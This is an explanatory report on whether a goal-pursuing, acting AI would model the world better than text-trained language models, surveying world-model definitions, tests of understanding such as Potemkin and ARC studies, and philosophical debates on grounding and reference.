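# Would a truly agentic AI model reality far better than a language model? Fluency, understanding and what acting adds

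## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and then usually train further on instructions and tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models and can converse on almost any subject. Many researchers doubt that this fluency comes with a sound picture of the world the words describe. Some of them argue that a truly agentic system, one that pursued goals and learned from the results of its own actions, would model reality far better than today's language models do. This report calls that the agency claim. An agent here is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals and receives feedback from its environment, though some philosophers require much more of an agent.

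Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward, through trial and error), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He said a system learns to predict what will happen by doing things and seeing what follows. His former student Khurram Javed adds in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that people can never prepare data on everything there is to learn about the world. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, agrees with Sutton more about the problem than about the solution. Melanie Mitchell reports in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, but LeCun's own research programme focuses on a new architecture.

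On the other side, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Mitchell quotes, says that a network that learns to predict the next word accurately across many texts is learning a world model, because text is a projection of the world. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* (2025) that he once thought a system probably had to act to understand everyday physics, but that video generators now seem to learn it by watching. Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Scientific American, in *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, that the language model "already has a very good world model", although nobody yet knows how to keep one updated from live input.

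### How a language model is made

In the first stage, pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token given the ones before it, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers on its internal connections, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After "To be or not to", a trained network should give "be" most of the probability. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the usual corpus as trillions of words from websites, books, articles and other sources, including code. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions.

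Instruction tuning comes next. The makers train the base model on selected pairs of prompts and good responses. They then train it on human rankings of its answers, in which helpful, honest and harmless answers rank higher.

In the third stage, called reinforcement learning with tools, the model learns from outcomes. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program. The model writes out intermediate reasoning and a command to run the program's tests. The computer runs the command and returns the error message as more text, and the model changes the code and runs the tests again. A scorer checks whether the tests pass, and training raises the probability of the sequences that scored well. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this training goes into a leading model. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports Sutskever saying that companies now use more computation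 for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, but he gave what people say on Twitter as his source.

The leading models of 2026 therefore learn partly from the results of their own outputs, and not only from text that other people wrote for their own purposes. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model pre-trained to predict tokens does nothing else. This inference leaves out the later stages of training, and a training objective does not fully describe the system it shaped.

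Because leading models have acted as well as trained on text, their test results are hard to use as evidence for either side. Passing a test of world modelling doesn't show that text was enough, and failing one also counts to some degree against acting, at least in the amounts and settings tried so far. A clean test of text alone requires base models, or small networks whose whole training history is recorded.

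Sutton replies that a model stops learning once a company releases it. He points out in Sequoia Capital's interview that its weights never change after that, however many people talk to it. The model can still use what appears in the current conversation, a point Patel pressed him on, but this doesn't change the weights.

### Three things people call a world model

The idea of a world model is older than the field of AI. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out alternatives, choose the best and so act more safely and competently. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) traces the idea from Craik to SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s that answered questions about toy blocks using a hand-built model of them, and then to the roboticist Rodney Brooks,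 who by the late 1980s had given up on such models because "the world is its own best model". Brooks's view complicates the agency claim, because a machine that can observe its surroundings at any time has less need for an internal model of them. Acting may therefore sometimes replace the model that the claim expects it to build.

Deep learning revived the term "world model" but made its meaning less clear. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, complain that the term now covers predictors of what comes next, compressed representations of a scene, and models of causal mechanisms. In the broadest sense, a world model is any internal structure that a system can use to work out how some part of the world is or will be. Three narrower senses are worth distinguishing, and a town with a river, a bridge and a longer route by ring road can illustrate them. Each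 morning, a driver leaves Station Square for the hospital on the far bank.

A *state representation* is an internal encoding of the current situation, for example that the car is at Station Square facing north and that the bridge is jammed.

A *transition model* predicts the next state from the present state and an action, written P(next state | state, action). For example, if a car is at Station Square facing north, a left turn puts it on Mill Street with a probability close to 1. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) treats the transition model as the core of a world model, and Sutton uses "a model of the world" to mean the same thing.

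A *causal model* represents which variables influence which. For example, rain slows traffic and a jam delays a driver, but the driver's late arrival does not cause the jam, however reliably the two occur together. A system with such a model can work out what would happen if someone set one of these variables directly, such as if the council closed the bridge to lorries, even though no council has ever done it.

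A system can have a state representation and no transition model. Think of a phone that shows the car's coordinates as a dot on a blank screen. The position is right to within a few metres, and nothing on the phone determines where a left turn leads. The separation is less clean when the state is hidden and the system has to infer it. In a tunnel the phone loses its signal, and to keep the dot in place it must combine its last estimate with the car's movements. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the standard rule for this, known as Bayesian filtering:

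P(sₜ | history) ∝ P(oₜ | sₜ) · ∫ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) P(sₜ₋₁ | earlier history) dsₜ₋₁

Here s is the state, a the action and o the observation. The first factor after the integral sign is a transition model, so a network that accurately tracks something its input never shows directly probably encodes something about how that thing changes. It may not be able to use this to look ahead, however. Millière and Buckner write that in a network trained on move records from the board game Othello, the encoding of the board guides the next move, but they know of no evidence that the network plays out possible continuations.

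A transition model, in turn, need not be causal. Say the bridge is clear on half of all mornings and jammed on the other half, and that a crossing is quick when the bridge is clear and slow when it is jammed. Local drivers listen to the traffic news. They take the bridge on 90% of clear mornings and on 10% of jammed ones. A log records where each driver was, which way he went and how long he took, but nothing about the radio. Out of every 100 departures in the log, 45 went over a clear bridge and 5 over a jammed one, so

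P(quick | Station Square, bridge) = 45/50 = 0.9.

As a forecast about local drivers this is exactly right. Now send a visitor over the bridge every morning, whatever the radio reports. Her crossing is quick on half of the mornings:

P(quick | Station Square, do(bridge)) = 0.5.

The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks an action set from outside. A visitor who relied on the log to plan would overestimate her chances by 40 percentage points, and adding more entries of the same kind would never correct her estimate.

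According to Kori and Russo, the two numbers agree if the actions were random, or if nothing outside the recorded state influenced both the action and the outcome (plus two technical conditions, one of which is that each action occurs in each state). Otherwise the transition model is "only a predictive conditional". In the town, someone could meet the first condition by tossing a coin each morning to decide the route, which requires a driver willing to act. Someone could instead meet the second by adding the radio report to the log, which requires only better records. Much of the dispute over agency depends on how often better records are available. Neither change would give the visitor a whole causal model. She would know what her own choice of route does, but not what closing the bridge to lorries would do to the ring road.

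Mitchell describes a similar ranking by Jacob Andreas of MIT, which orders models by the questions they can be used to answer. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes the forces can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were 5% heavier. On the evidence she had then, Mitchell placed language models at the first two levels and saw little evidence that they had reached the third.

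### Passive and active learning

Passive learning is learning from data that the learner had no part in producing, while active learning is learning from the results of actions the learner chose. Someone who reads every guidebook to the town, watches its traffic cameras and studies the log of other people's journeys learns passively, even though the log records actions. Someone who drives around and notes what happens learns actively. By these definitions, pre-training is passive and reinforcement learning with tools is active, although engineers choose the environments beforehand.

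Models can learn different things from different kinds of passive data. Camera footage without any record of the drivers' choices supports forecasts such as "60% of cars turn left here", but Zhu notes that such predictors average over whatever the people on film happened to do, which limits their use for planning. Text is richer in one respect, because it often describes both what someone did and what happened as a result. When a written record alternates between actions and observations, Zhu observes, ordinary next-token prediction trains a transition model wherever the next words describe an outcome, and a policy (a rule for choosing actions) wherever they describe what someone did. Next-token prediction is therefore not limited to learning word patterns. However, Zhu cautions that standard pre-training does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long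 interactions.

By acting, a learner gains control over its evidence. It can toss the coin, and it can go to the streets where its predictions are worst. *Agentic World Modeling* adds that the experience an agent generates tends to cover the situations where its decisions matter. However, physical trials are slow and can break things, and many situations cannot be reset for a second attempt.

### Four claims in one

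The agency claim bundles together four statements that can be true or false separately:

1. Language models lack a good world model.
2. Passive training on text is the reason.
3. Pursuing goals and acting would supply what is missing.
4. The gain would be large.

People who seem to disagree about part 1 are often using "world model" in different senses. Kanazawa can say that language models have a very good world model while Sutton says they have none, partly because Sutton means a transition model that corrects itself when a prediction fails. Anyone who wants to test the claim fairly has to specify which sense they mean first.

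The usual argument for part 2 is based on the training objective. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues roughly that training rewards a high probability for the observed text, that a system can assign that probability without modelling how states of the world change, and that no objective therefore forces its internal structure to be causally consistent. The conclusion follows, but it is weaker than part 2 needs. Such a structure may still arise because it helps prediction, and the paper accepts that this happens in narrow, well-covered domains. The words "passive" and "text" in part 2 also point to two different possible causes. LeCun and Browning blame text in their remark, while Sutton blames passivity. If Hassabis is right about video, an entirely passive system can still learn how a glass falls, which makes text the more likely cause, at least for everyday physics.

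Part 3 is the claim that acting would be enough, not that it is necessary. Hassabis's observation is evidence only against acting being necessary, so it doesn't count against part 3.

Part 4, that the improvement is large enough to count as "far better", can be false even if the earlier parts are true. Suppose the town has 1,000 junctions, and a model trained on text correctly predicts where a turn leads at 700 of them. That is a poor model of a town, and passive training on text is the reason, because the other 300 junctions are in back streets that nobody has written about. Suppose the model then drives a car, learns from its own turns, and gets every junction it reaches right. Driving takes time and fuel, and there is only enough for 30 new junctions. The model ends with 730 correct, a gain of three percentage points.

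The gain can be smaller still because the claim compares an agent with today's language models, which have already done some acting of their own during reinforcement learning. Whatever they learned from it belongs to the baseline. On the other hand, a town under permanent roadworks would favour the agent, since the score of a model with fixed weights would fall from 700 month by month while the car kept up with the changes. Sutton and Javed think the real world is much more like that town.

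## How fluency is told apart from understanding

The first part of the agency claim, that language models lack a good world model, has to reckon with the fact that these models describe the world correctly most of the time. Many people draw a natural conclusion from this:

1. The system speaks correctly about X.
2. Whatever speaks correctly about X understands X.
3. Therefore the system understands X.

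The second premise is reliable enough among people that schools depend on it. Researchers also use a careful version of it. *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026) argues that similar behaviour in similar environments points to similar internal models. It cites a study by Luo and colleagues in which language models predicted the results of neuroscience studies with 81.4% accuracy, against 63.4% for human experts. The paper's author still doubts that this amounts to genuine understanding. Two thought experiments from the early 1980s give reasons for that doubt.

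### The Chinese room and the lookup table

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the shapes, follows the rules and passes other shapes back. The rules are so good that the people outside think a native speaker is answering, but Searle still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

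The main reply, the systems reply, is that Searle should have asked whether the whole system of man, rulebook, characters and notes understands Chinese, because he is only its processor. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work in an open field, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics say that he would then be running a second system whose abilities he needn't share, and neither side has persuaded the other.

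At most, the Chinese room thought experiment shows that a system can answer correctly without understanding words the way an English speaker understands English. It doesn't show that the system lacks a world model. If the rules yield correct answers about which bridge is jammed this morning, the notes in the room must contain current information about traffic on the bridges.

Searle's argument covers every program, whereas Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's later story of an octopus that taps an undersea cable concerns learning from text. If his argument rules out understanding in language models, it also rules it out in agents that run on computers. Critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replied that the man in the room would only receive more symbols, some of them from the camera, and would hand out symbols that moved the arms without his knowing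 it.

Ned Block's machine, from 1981, is simpler. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. It talks as well as its programmers do, but it only searches a list. Two systems can therefore say all the same things while only one of them is intelligent, and the difference lies in how they produce their answers. Millière and Buckner present the machine as a counterexample to the Turing test, which judges a machine by its conversation.

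The usual reply is that nobody could store such a table. Suppose each word leaves only ten sensible choices for the next one. A conversation of 100 words can then go 10¹⁰⁰ ways, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't hurt Block's argument, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, which an imaginary case can refute. But the reply matters a good deal for judging machines that exist. Millière and Buckner point out that language models produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount, so they can't literally be Block's machine.

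For the town in the previous section, a table of the best route between every pair of its 1,000 junctions has 999,000 entries. If any of ten streets may be closed on a given day, the table has to cover 1,024 combinations and grows to more than a billion entries. A street map, a list of the day's closures and a search method give the same answers from a few thousand facts. Correct answers to enough varied questions are therefore evidence, though not proof, that a system has something like the map. A system can also answer most questions correctly with rules of thumb that need very little storage, such as taking the ring road for any trip across the river. The current dispute about language models is mostly about how far they rely on such rules.

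### What researchers mean by understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, admit that humanlike understanding has no rigorous definition. In their working description, it rests on concepts, which are internal mental models of categories, situations, events and one's own internal states, linked by causal knowledge. These models let people make robust predictions, work out what would have happened otherwise and intervene to test hypotheses. They are close to causal models in the sense given earlier. Mitchell and Krakauer also allow that correlations on an enormous scale might serve the same function as human concepts and deserve to count as a new form of understanding.

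Mitchell and Krakauer cite a survey of 480 researchers in natural-language processing, 51% of whom agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The other 49% disagreed. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022) ran the survey in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The question was about what is possible in principle, so the even split is weak evidence about any particular model.

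Part of the disagreement is about consciousness. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) asks readers to consider a being that differs from a human only in lacking conscious experience. Readers who deny that it understands are using a definition that requires consciousness, while those who say it does are using a functional one. The functional definition is the relevant one here, because the agency claim is about how well a system models reality, and a taxi driver who knew every junction would have an excellent model of the town even without conscious experience.

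Kyle Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal competence, the ability to produce grammatical, well-structured sentences, from functional competence, the ability to use language to get things done in the world. Functional competence also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of the situation and some grasp of other people's intentions. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is" shows formal competence. Working out that the cabinet will probably stay locked if someone drops the keys in the river takes functional competence. *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* recounts that Mahowald and colleagues rated language models near human level in formal competence and much weaker in functional competence. They also pointed out that the human brain has distinct networks for language and for thought, so skill in one needn't bring skill in the other.

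van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, think that this verdict needs more nuance. They add that nobody can observe another person's understanding directly. People attribute it to each other because doing so helps to predict behaviour. On this view, the way to decide whether a model understands haiku is to see whether that assumption predicts what it will get right.

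Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025) describe three grades of understanding, rather than asking whether a network understands or not. Each grade is defined by what the network has learned to connect. At the conceptual grade, the network has a single internal feature for a thing that can appear in many ways, such as a bridge mentioned in English or in French. At the next grade, understanding of the state of the world, it links these features into facts and updates them as things change, for example when a bridge that was jammed in the morning is clear by noon. The highest grade, principled understanding, requires a general procedure in place of a list of memorised facts, such as finding routes on a map instead of looking them up in a table. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that a network can run several mechanisms in parallel. A model may use both a general procedure and shallow shortcuts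 for the same task, which would make its errors look odd to a person.

Understanding can also be defined purely by behaviour. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) treats a domain as a set of questions, and understanding the domain as the ability to answer them satisfactorily. Block's machine would meet this definition, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that on accounts that require internal models, a system without satisfactory ones may still lack understanding. The behavioural definition does suggest a test. Most domains have too many questions to ask them all, so a tester draws a random sample. If a system answers 300 randomly drawn questions without an error, the tester can be about 95% confident that its error rate on questions drawn in the same way is below 1%. *Understanding Understanding* adds that an explanation counts for more than a bare answer, because it in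 effect answers many similar questions. Someone who correctly explains what a haiku is, for example, should be able to recognise one.

### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models meet that expectation in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

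They start from why exams work on people. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways, which form a set F_h. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S that is enough to rule out all the human mistakes:

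if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A language model may interpret a concept in a way that no human would. If that interpretation gives the right answers to the exam questions but wrong answers to other questions, the model passes the exam without understanding the concept.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether language models that define a concept correctly can also apply it. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After each correct definition, the model had to classify examples, produce an example under set constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The models got about 27% of the classifications, 40% of the productions and 40% of the edits wrong. The paper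 reports the classification figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate on questions where guessing would be right half the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then judged that the word didn't rhyme.

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* argues that the doubling inflates the numbers, but it then halves all three error rates, although the paper had doubled only the one for classification. Its better objection is that nobody gave the tasks to people. Students memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone for humans either. The post's author guesses that people would fail less often than the models did. Mancoridis and colleagues address this objection only with examples of mistakes they think a person who understood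 the concept wouldn't make.

Another reason for care is that some of the measured failures are probably failures of calculation rather than understanding. Claude 3.5 made no errors when it produced or edited examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 failed every production task in game theory. Some of those game theory tasks required a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A person who understands Pareto optimality well could need several attempts to produce such a table.

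In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) applied the idea to newer models, replacing the original 32 concepts with ARC, a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to use each rule in five more ways: write it as a program, sort valid pairs from invalid ones, invent a new pair, repair a corrupted pair and work back from an output to a possible input. The models solved 63% to 89% of the first ARC set's public training puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new handmade puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

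Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that passed each of five independent tests 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time. The arithmetic doesn't explain why models often contradicted their own rule even when the program they had written for it was correct. The study has no human scores for the five tests, and most of the models ran at low reasoning effort. The models of 2026 thus still show a gap between stating a rule and using it, but nobody can yet say how much wider it is than the gap in people.

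### Failures no human would make

Results like these don't by themselves show that the models don't understand, although people often draw that conclusion. It also requires the premise that a failure no human would make shows a lack of understanding, which is false as a general rule. Plenty of people who can explain long multiplication get the product of two eight-digit numbers wrong, a mistake no working calculator makes. Nobody concludes that these people don't understand multiplication, because they only lost track of a digit.

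Cognitive scientists call this the difference between performance, what someone does on a given occasion, and competence, the underlying ability. Language models have their own sources of performance error. For example, they receive text as tokens, which don't mark syllables or sounds, so a haiku or a rhyme is harder for them than for a child who can hear one.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models for the rule as well as the answer to puzzles from ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles built around ideas such as "inside and outside". When the puzzles came as images, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the intended rule for 23.5% of them but produced the correct grid for only 5.8%, so scoring the grids alone would have underrated its grasp of the rules.

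If every failure can be put down to performance, no result could count against a model's competence. Anyone who uses this defence should have separate evidence that the model has the ability, such as the stated rules in this case, or should show that the failures go away when the model gets more time or an easier format.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue formally for a narrower conclusion, that exams written for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand in the same ways people do. That conclusion stands, but if passing doesn't mean the same thing for a model as for a person, failing may not either. In practice, an odd failure mainly shows that a tester can't infer a model's other abilities from the questions it gets right, the way a teacher can with a pupil.

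Many of the failures that critics once cited have also disappeared. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) cites ConceptARC scores of 25% for GPT-4 and 91% for humans. In the 2025 study, which counted only first attempts, OpenAI's o3 scored 77.1% on the text version and humans scored 73%. Scores rose even more on ARC-AGI-2, a much harder successor to the original ARC. In May 2025 o3 scored 3.0%, and a table OpenAI published in September 2026 gives its GPT-6 Astra 95.0%.

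OpenAI's figure is self-reported, and developers have had years to train models for ARC's format. The rise in scores doesn't show that text is enough, since such models are also trained by reinforcement learning. But it weakens any argument that a model's failure today shows a lasting lack of understanding.

### What a high score leaves open

A test score doesn't show how a system found its answers. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes a network that learned to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. It did well on pictures like those in its training set, partly because the malignant lesions in that set more often had a ruler beside them. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a test that involved picking the statement that fitted an argument. Mitchell and Krakauer report that words such as "not" helped to give away the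 right answer, and that BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing when researchers rewrote the test to remove such clues.

Agents take shortcuts too. Mitchell also describes a system that learned the video game Breakout by playing it, moving a paddle to bat a ball at bricks. It chose its own actions and learned from their results, which should lead to better understanding if the agency claim is right. When researchers moved the paddle a few pixels up or down, its performance collapsed. It had apparently learned patterns of pixels in one version of the game, and acting within that version did not require it to learn anything more general.

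Current models make subtler versions of the same mistake. In the ConceptARC study, o3 slightly outscored humans on the text puzzles, but about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that missed the intended idea. The figure for humans was about 7%, although Beger and colleagues couldn't classify roughly a fifth of the human rules. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This worked on every example shown but failed on the test grid.

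One correct answer per puzzle can't reveal much about such rules. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave models ten test grids for each of 1,600 new puzzles. It tested only models with publicly available weights, which are not the strongest. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right on 93.21% of the puzzles and all ten on 23.17%. It got 63.48% of all the grids right. If it had had that same chance on every grid, independently of the others, it would have got all ten right on only about 1% of the puzzles. So the model probably had the whole rule on a fair number of puzzles, and on many others it had part of one or applied it unreliably.

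Mondorf and colleagues also trained a far smaller network from scratch on the puzzles' own examples. Without taking any actions, it fully solved 2% of the puzzles with three examples per puzzle and 58.3% with 24. For rules of this kind, more examples produced much of the improvement one might have expected from trying things out.

However, more test questions wouldn't expose every wrong model. A forecaster that has learned the town's traffic log perfectly will get the best possible score on any number of new entries from the same drivers, but still overrate the visitor's chances on the bridge. To find the mistake, a tester would have to send cars over the bridge regardless of what the radio reports, or look inside the forecaster for anything that represents the state of the bridge.

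## Whether text alone can connect words to the world

A tester looking inside the traffic forecaster for a representation of the bridge needs to know what would make any number in there stand for a bridge. Philosophers use the term "grounding" for whatever connects a word or internal symbol to the thing it is about, beyond its relations to other words. According to a well-known argument, a machine that learns only from text can't have grounding.

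In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. An adult who already spoke another language would find this very hard, though perhaps not impossible. Scholars decipher ancient scripts in a similar way, using their own language and their knowledge of the world. But someone with no first language would just keep going from one string of meaningless characters to another. Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Language models compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that using vectors doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the numbers only summarise how words occur with other words.

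Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the worry to language models. They imagine two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands who telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself, although it has never seen the islands or things found there, such as coconuts. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They take meaning to be the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate.

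Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A language model learns only from form, that is, from which tokens follow which.
2. What a word means depends on a connection to something outside language, such as the thing it names or what a speaker intends by it.
3. Form alone cannot supply that connection.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn what words mean.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise has its critics.

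### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) rejected the idea that meaning needs a connection to things outside language. Millière and Buckner report that they pointed to words such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", which everyone understands although there is nothing clear to point at. On their view, a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, such as what people infer with it. People use these concepts when they write, so text contains a great deal of evidence about their roles. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that for words like "and" and "or", such roles are probably all there is to learn.

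"Bridge" is a harder case. If a description of the town mentions only how its places lie relative to one another, a reader could take "east" to mean west and "west" to mean east throughout. The description would be just as coherent, but it would fit the mirror image of the town. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the general point that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, and something outside the network has to determine which of them fits our world. Ordinary text leaves much less room for a mirror-image reading because it also includes statements such as "the sun rises in the east". The reader would have to reinterpret "rises" too, and then "morning". Each further sentence makes the reading harder to maintain but never rules it out.

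Other objections concern the theory itself. If a concept's meaning depends on its links to all the others, any change of opinion threatens to change the meaning of every word. Ned Block, who gave the theory one of its standard forms, also wanted the roles to extend from sensory input to behaviour, and a base model has neither in any straightforward sense.

Harnad thought that a system needs direct contact with only a basic set of things and can learn a good deal more from text. If it can recognise horses and stripes, the description "a horse with stripes" lets it recognise a zebra the first time it sees one, and "zebra" inherits its grounding from the other two words. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), where he questions GPT-4 about grounding, he distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through words. So his objection to a text-only model is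 that it has no basic set to start from.

### Borrowed reference

In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a name can refer to a thing through a chain of speakers that leads back to whoever first named it. A child who overhears "Ulan Bator" and thinks it is a mountain is still referring to the capital of Mongolia, so her belief is false. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2023) apply this argument to language models. The people who wrote a model's training text belong to such chains, so the model's words may refer to the same things as theirs, provided that the model counts as part of their linguistic community. If it does, text alone can connect its words to the world.

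The main difficulty is that Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe several responses. Steffen Koch argues that developers build the models to continue existing patterns of use, and that this takes the place of the speaker's intention. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement, arguing that mechanical repetition is enough to pass a name on. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare the models to a technology for copying text, whose output has meaning because the originals had it. They must then explain why models seem able to coin names for new things, such as the parts of a picture the model has just drawn with keyboard characters, and they suggest crediting a model with intentions wherever that best explains its behaviour.

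Søgaard (2025) raises a different worry in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, that reference becomes too easy to achieve. A network that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would be just as much a part of the causal chain. This is a serious problem if the chain is meant to explain understanding. It matters less for reference alone, since people can also pass on a name they know almost nothing about. In either case, borrowed reference adds nothing to what a model can predict.

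Coelho Mollo and Millière require more than a chain. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: links from words to the world, to sensory or motor representations, to other words, to a conversation partner's understanding, and to a database. They argue that only the link to the world solves the problem, because the others connect one representation to another without explaining how any representation came to be about anything.

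They set two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing through a chain of causes, and a history of learning or selection must have given the state the function of tracking that thing, so that the state can misrepresent it. The chain of causes may be long. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because others have told them, and a language model learns about uranium from the same sort of testimony.

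The required function is harder to find. Predicting the next token gives a network a standard of success, but that standard concerns only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a better one in the later stage of training, when people rank a model's answers and favour truthful ones. A false answer about whether the bridge is open then fails by a standard that depends on the bridge. The philosopher Patrick Butlin had already argued in 2021 that conversation with people could give chatbots concepts in common with us. But raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so the standard depends on the world indirectly, through their beliefs.

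Søgaard objects by imagining a base model that already answers so well that training on human feedback changes none of its weights. The models before and after this training are identical, but only the later one has the history that reference supposedly requires. If copies of both spread across the internet, some would refer to coconuts and others wouldn't, which Søgaard finds absurd. However, a perfect forgery of a banknote is physically identical to the real note and still isn't money. His example is an objection only if reference doesn't depend on history in the way money does, and the two sides disagree about exactly that.

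Søgaard sorts the debate into five positions. He separates inferential meaning (how pieces of text relate to each other) from referential meaning (how words relate to the world).

| What the models have | Where it comes from | Who has defended it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of meaning | Training on form gives only form | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| Inferential meaning only | Relations among concepts | Piantadosi and Hill |
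| Both kinds | An internal structure that mirrors the world | Søgaard, in earlier work |
| Both kinds | Membership of a chain of speakers | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch |
| Inferential meaning in all models, referential meaning only in chatbots trained on feedback | Feedback from people | Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière |

Søgaard suspects that people who deny the models any meaning mostly disagree with Piantadosi and Hill about terminology. A model can't memorise all of its training text, so it has to infer, and the dispute is over whether to call those inferences syntax. He now thinks that models have both kinds of meaning and get them from several sources. Internal structure may fix what colour words refer to, while proper names depend more on the chain of speakers.

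### What text-trained models share with perception

The position that appeals to mirrored structure depends on what networks learn. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested this with GPT-3, which had trained on text alone. They built small grid worlds out of keyboard characters, put a special character in each, and showed the model some examples labelled with words such as "left" or "north". Coelho Mollo and Millière report that GPT-3, unlike smaller models, could then handle new grids and related direction words that were not in the examples, even when the researchers rotated the grids.

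Patel and Pavlick ran a similar test with colours. They gave the model pairs such as "red" and [255, 0, 0], a code for the amounts of red, green and blue light that make the colour on a screen, and then asked for the codes of other colour words. GPT-3 again did well, but web pages often list colour names beside their codes, so it may have memorised the codes for common colours. The rotated grids are better evidence because the usual association between a word and a position no longer gives the right answer.

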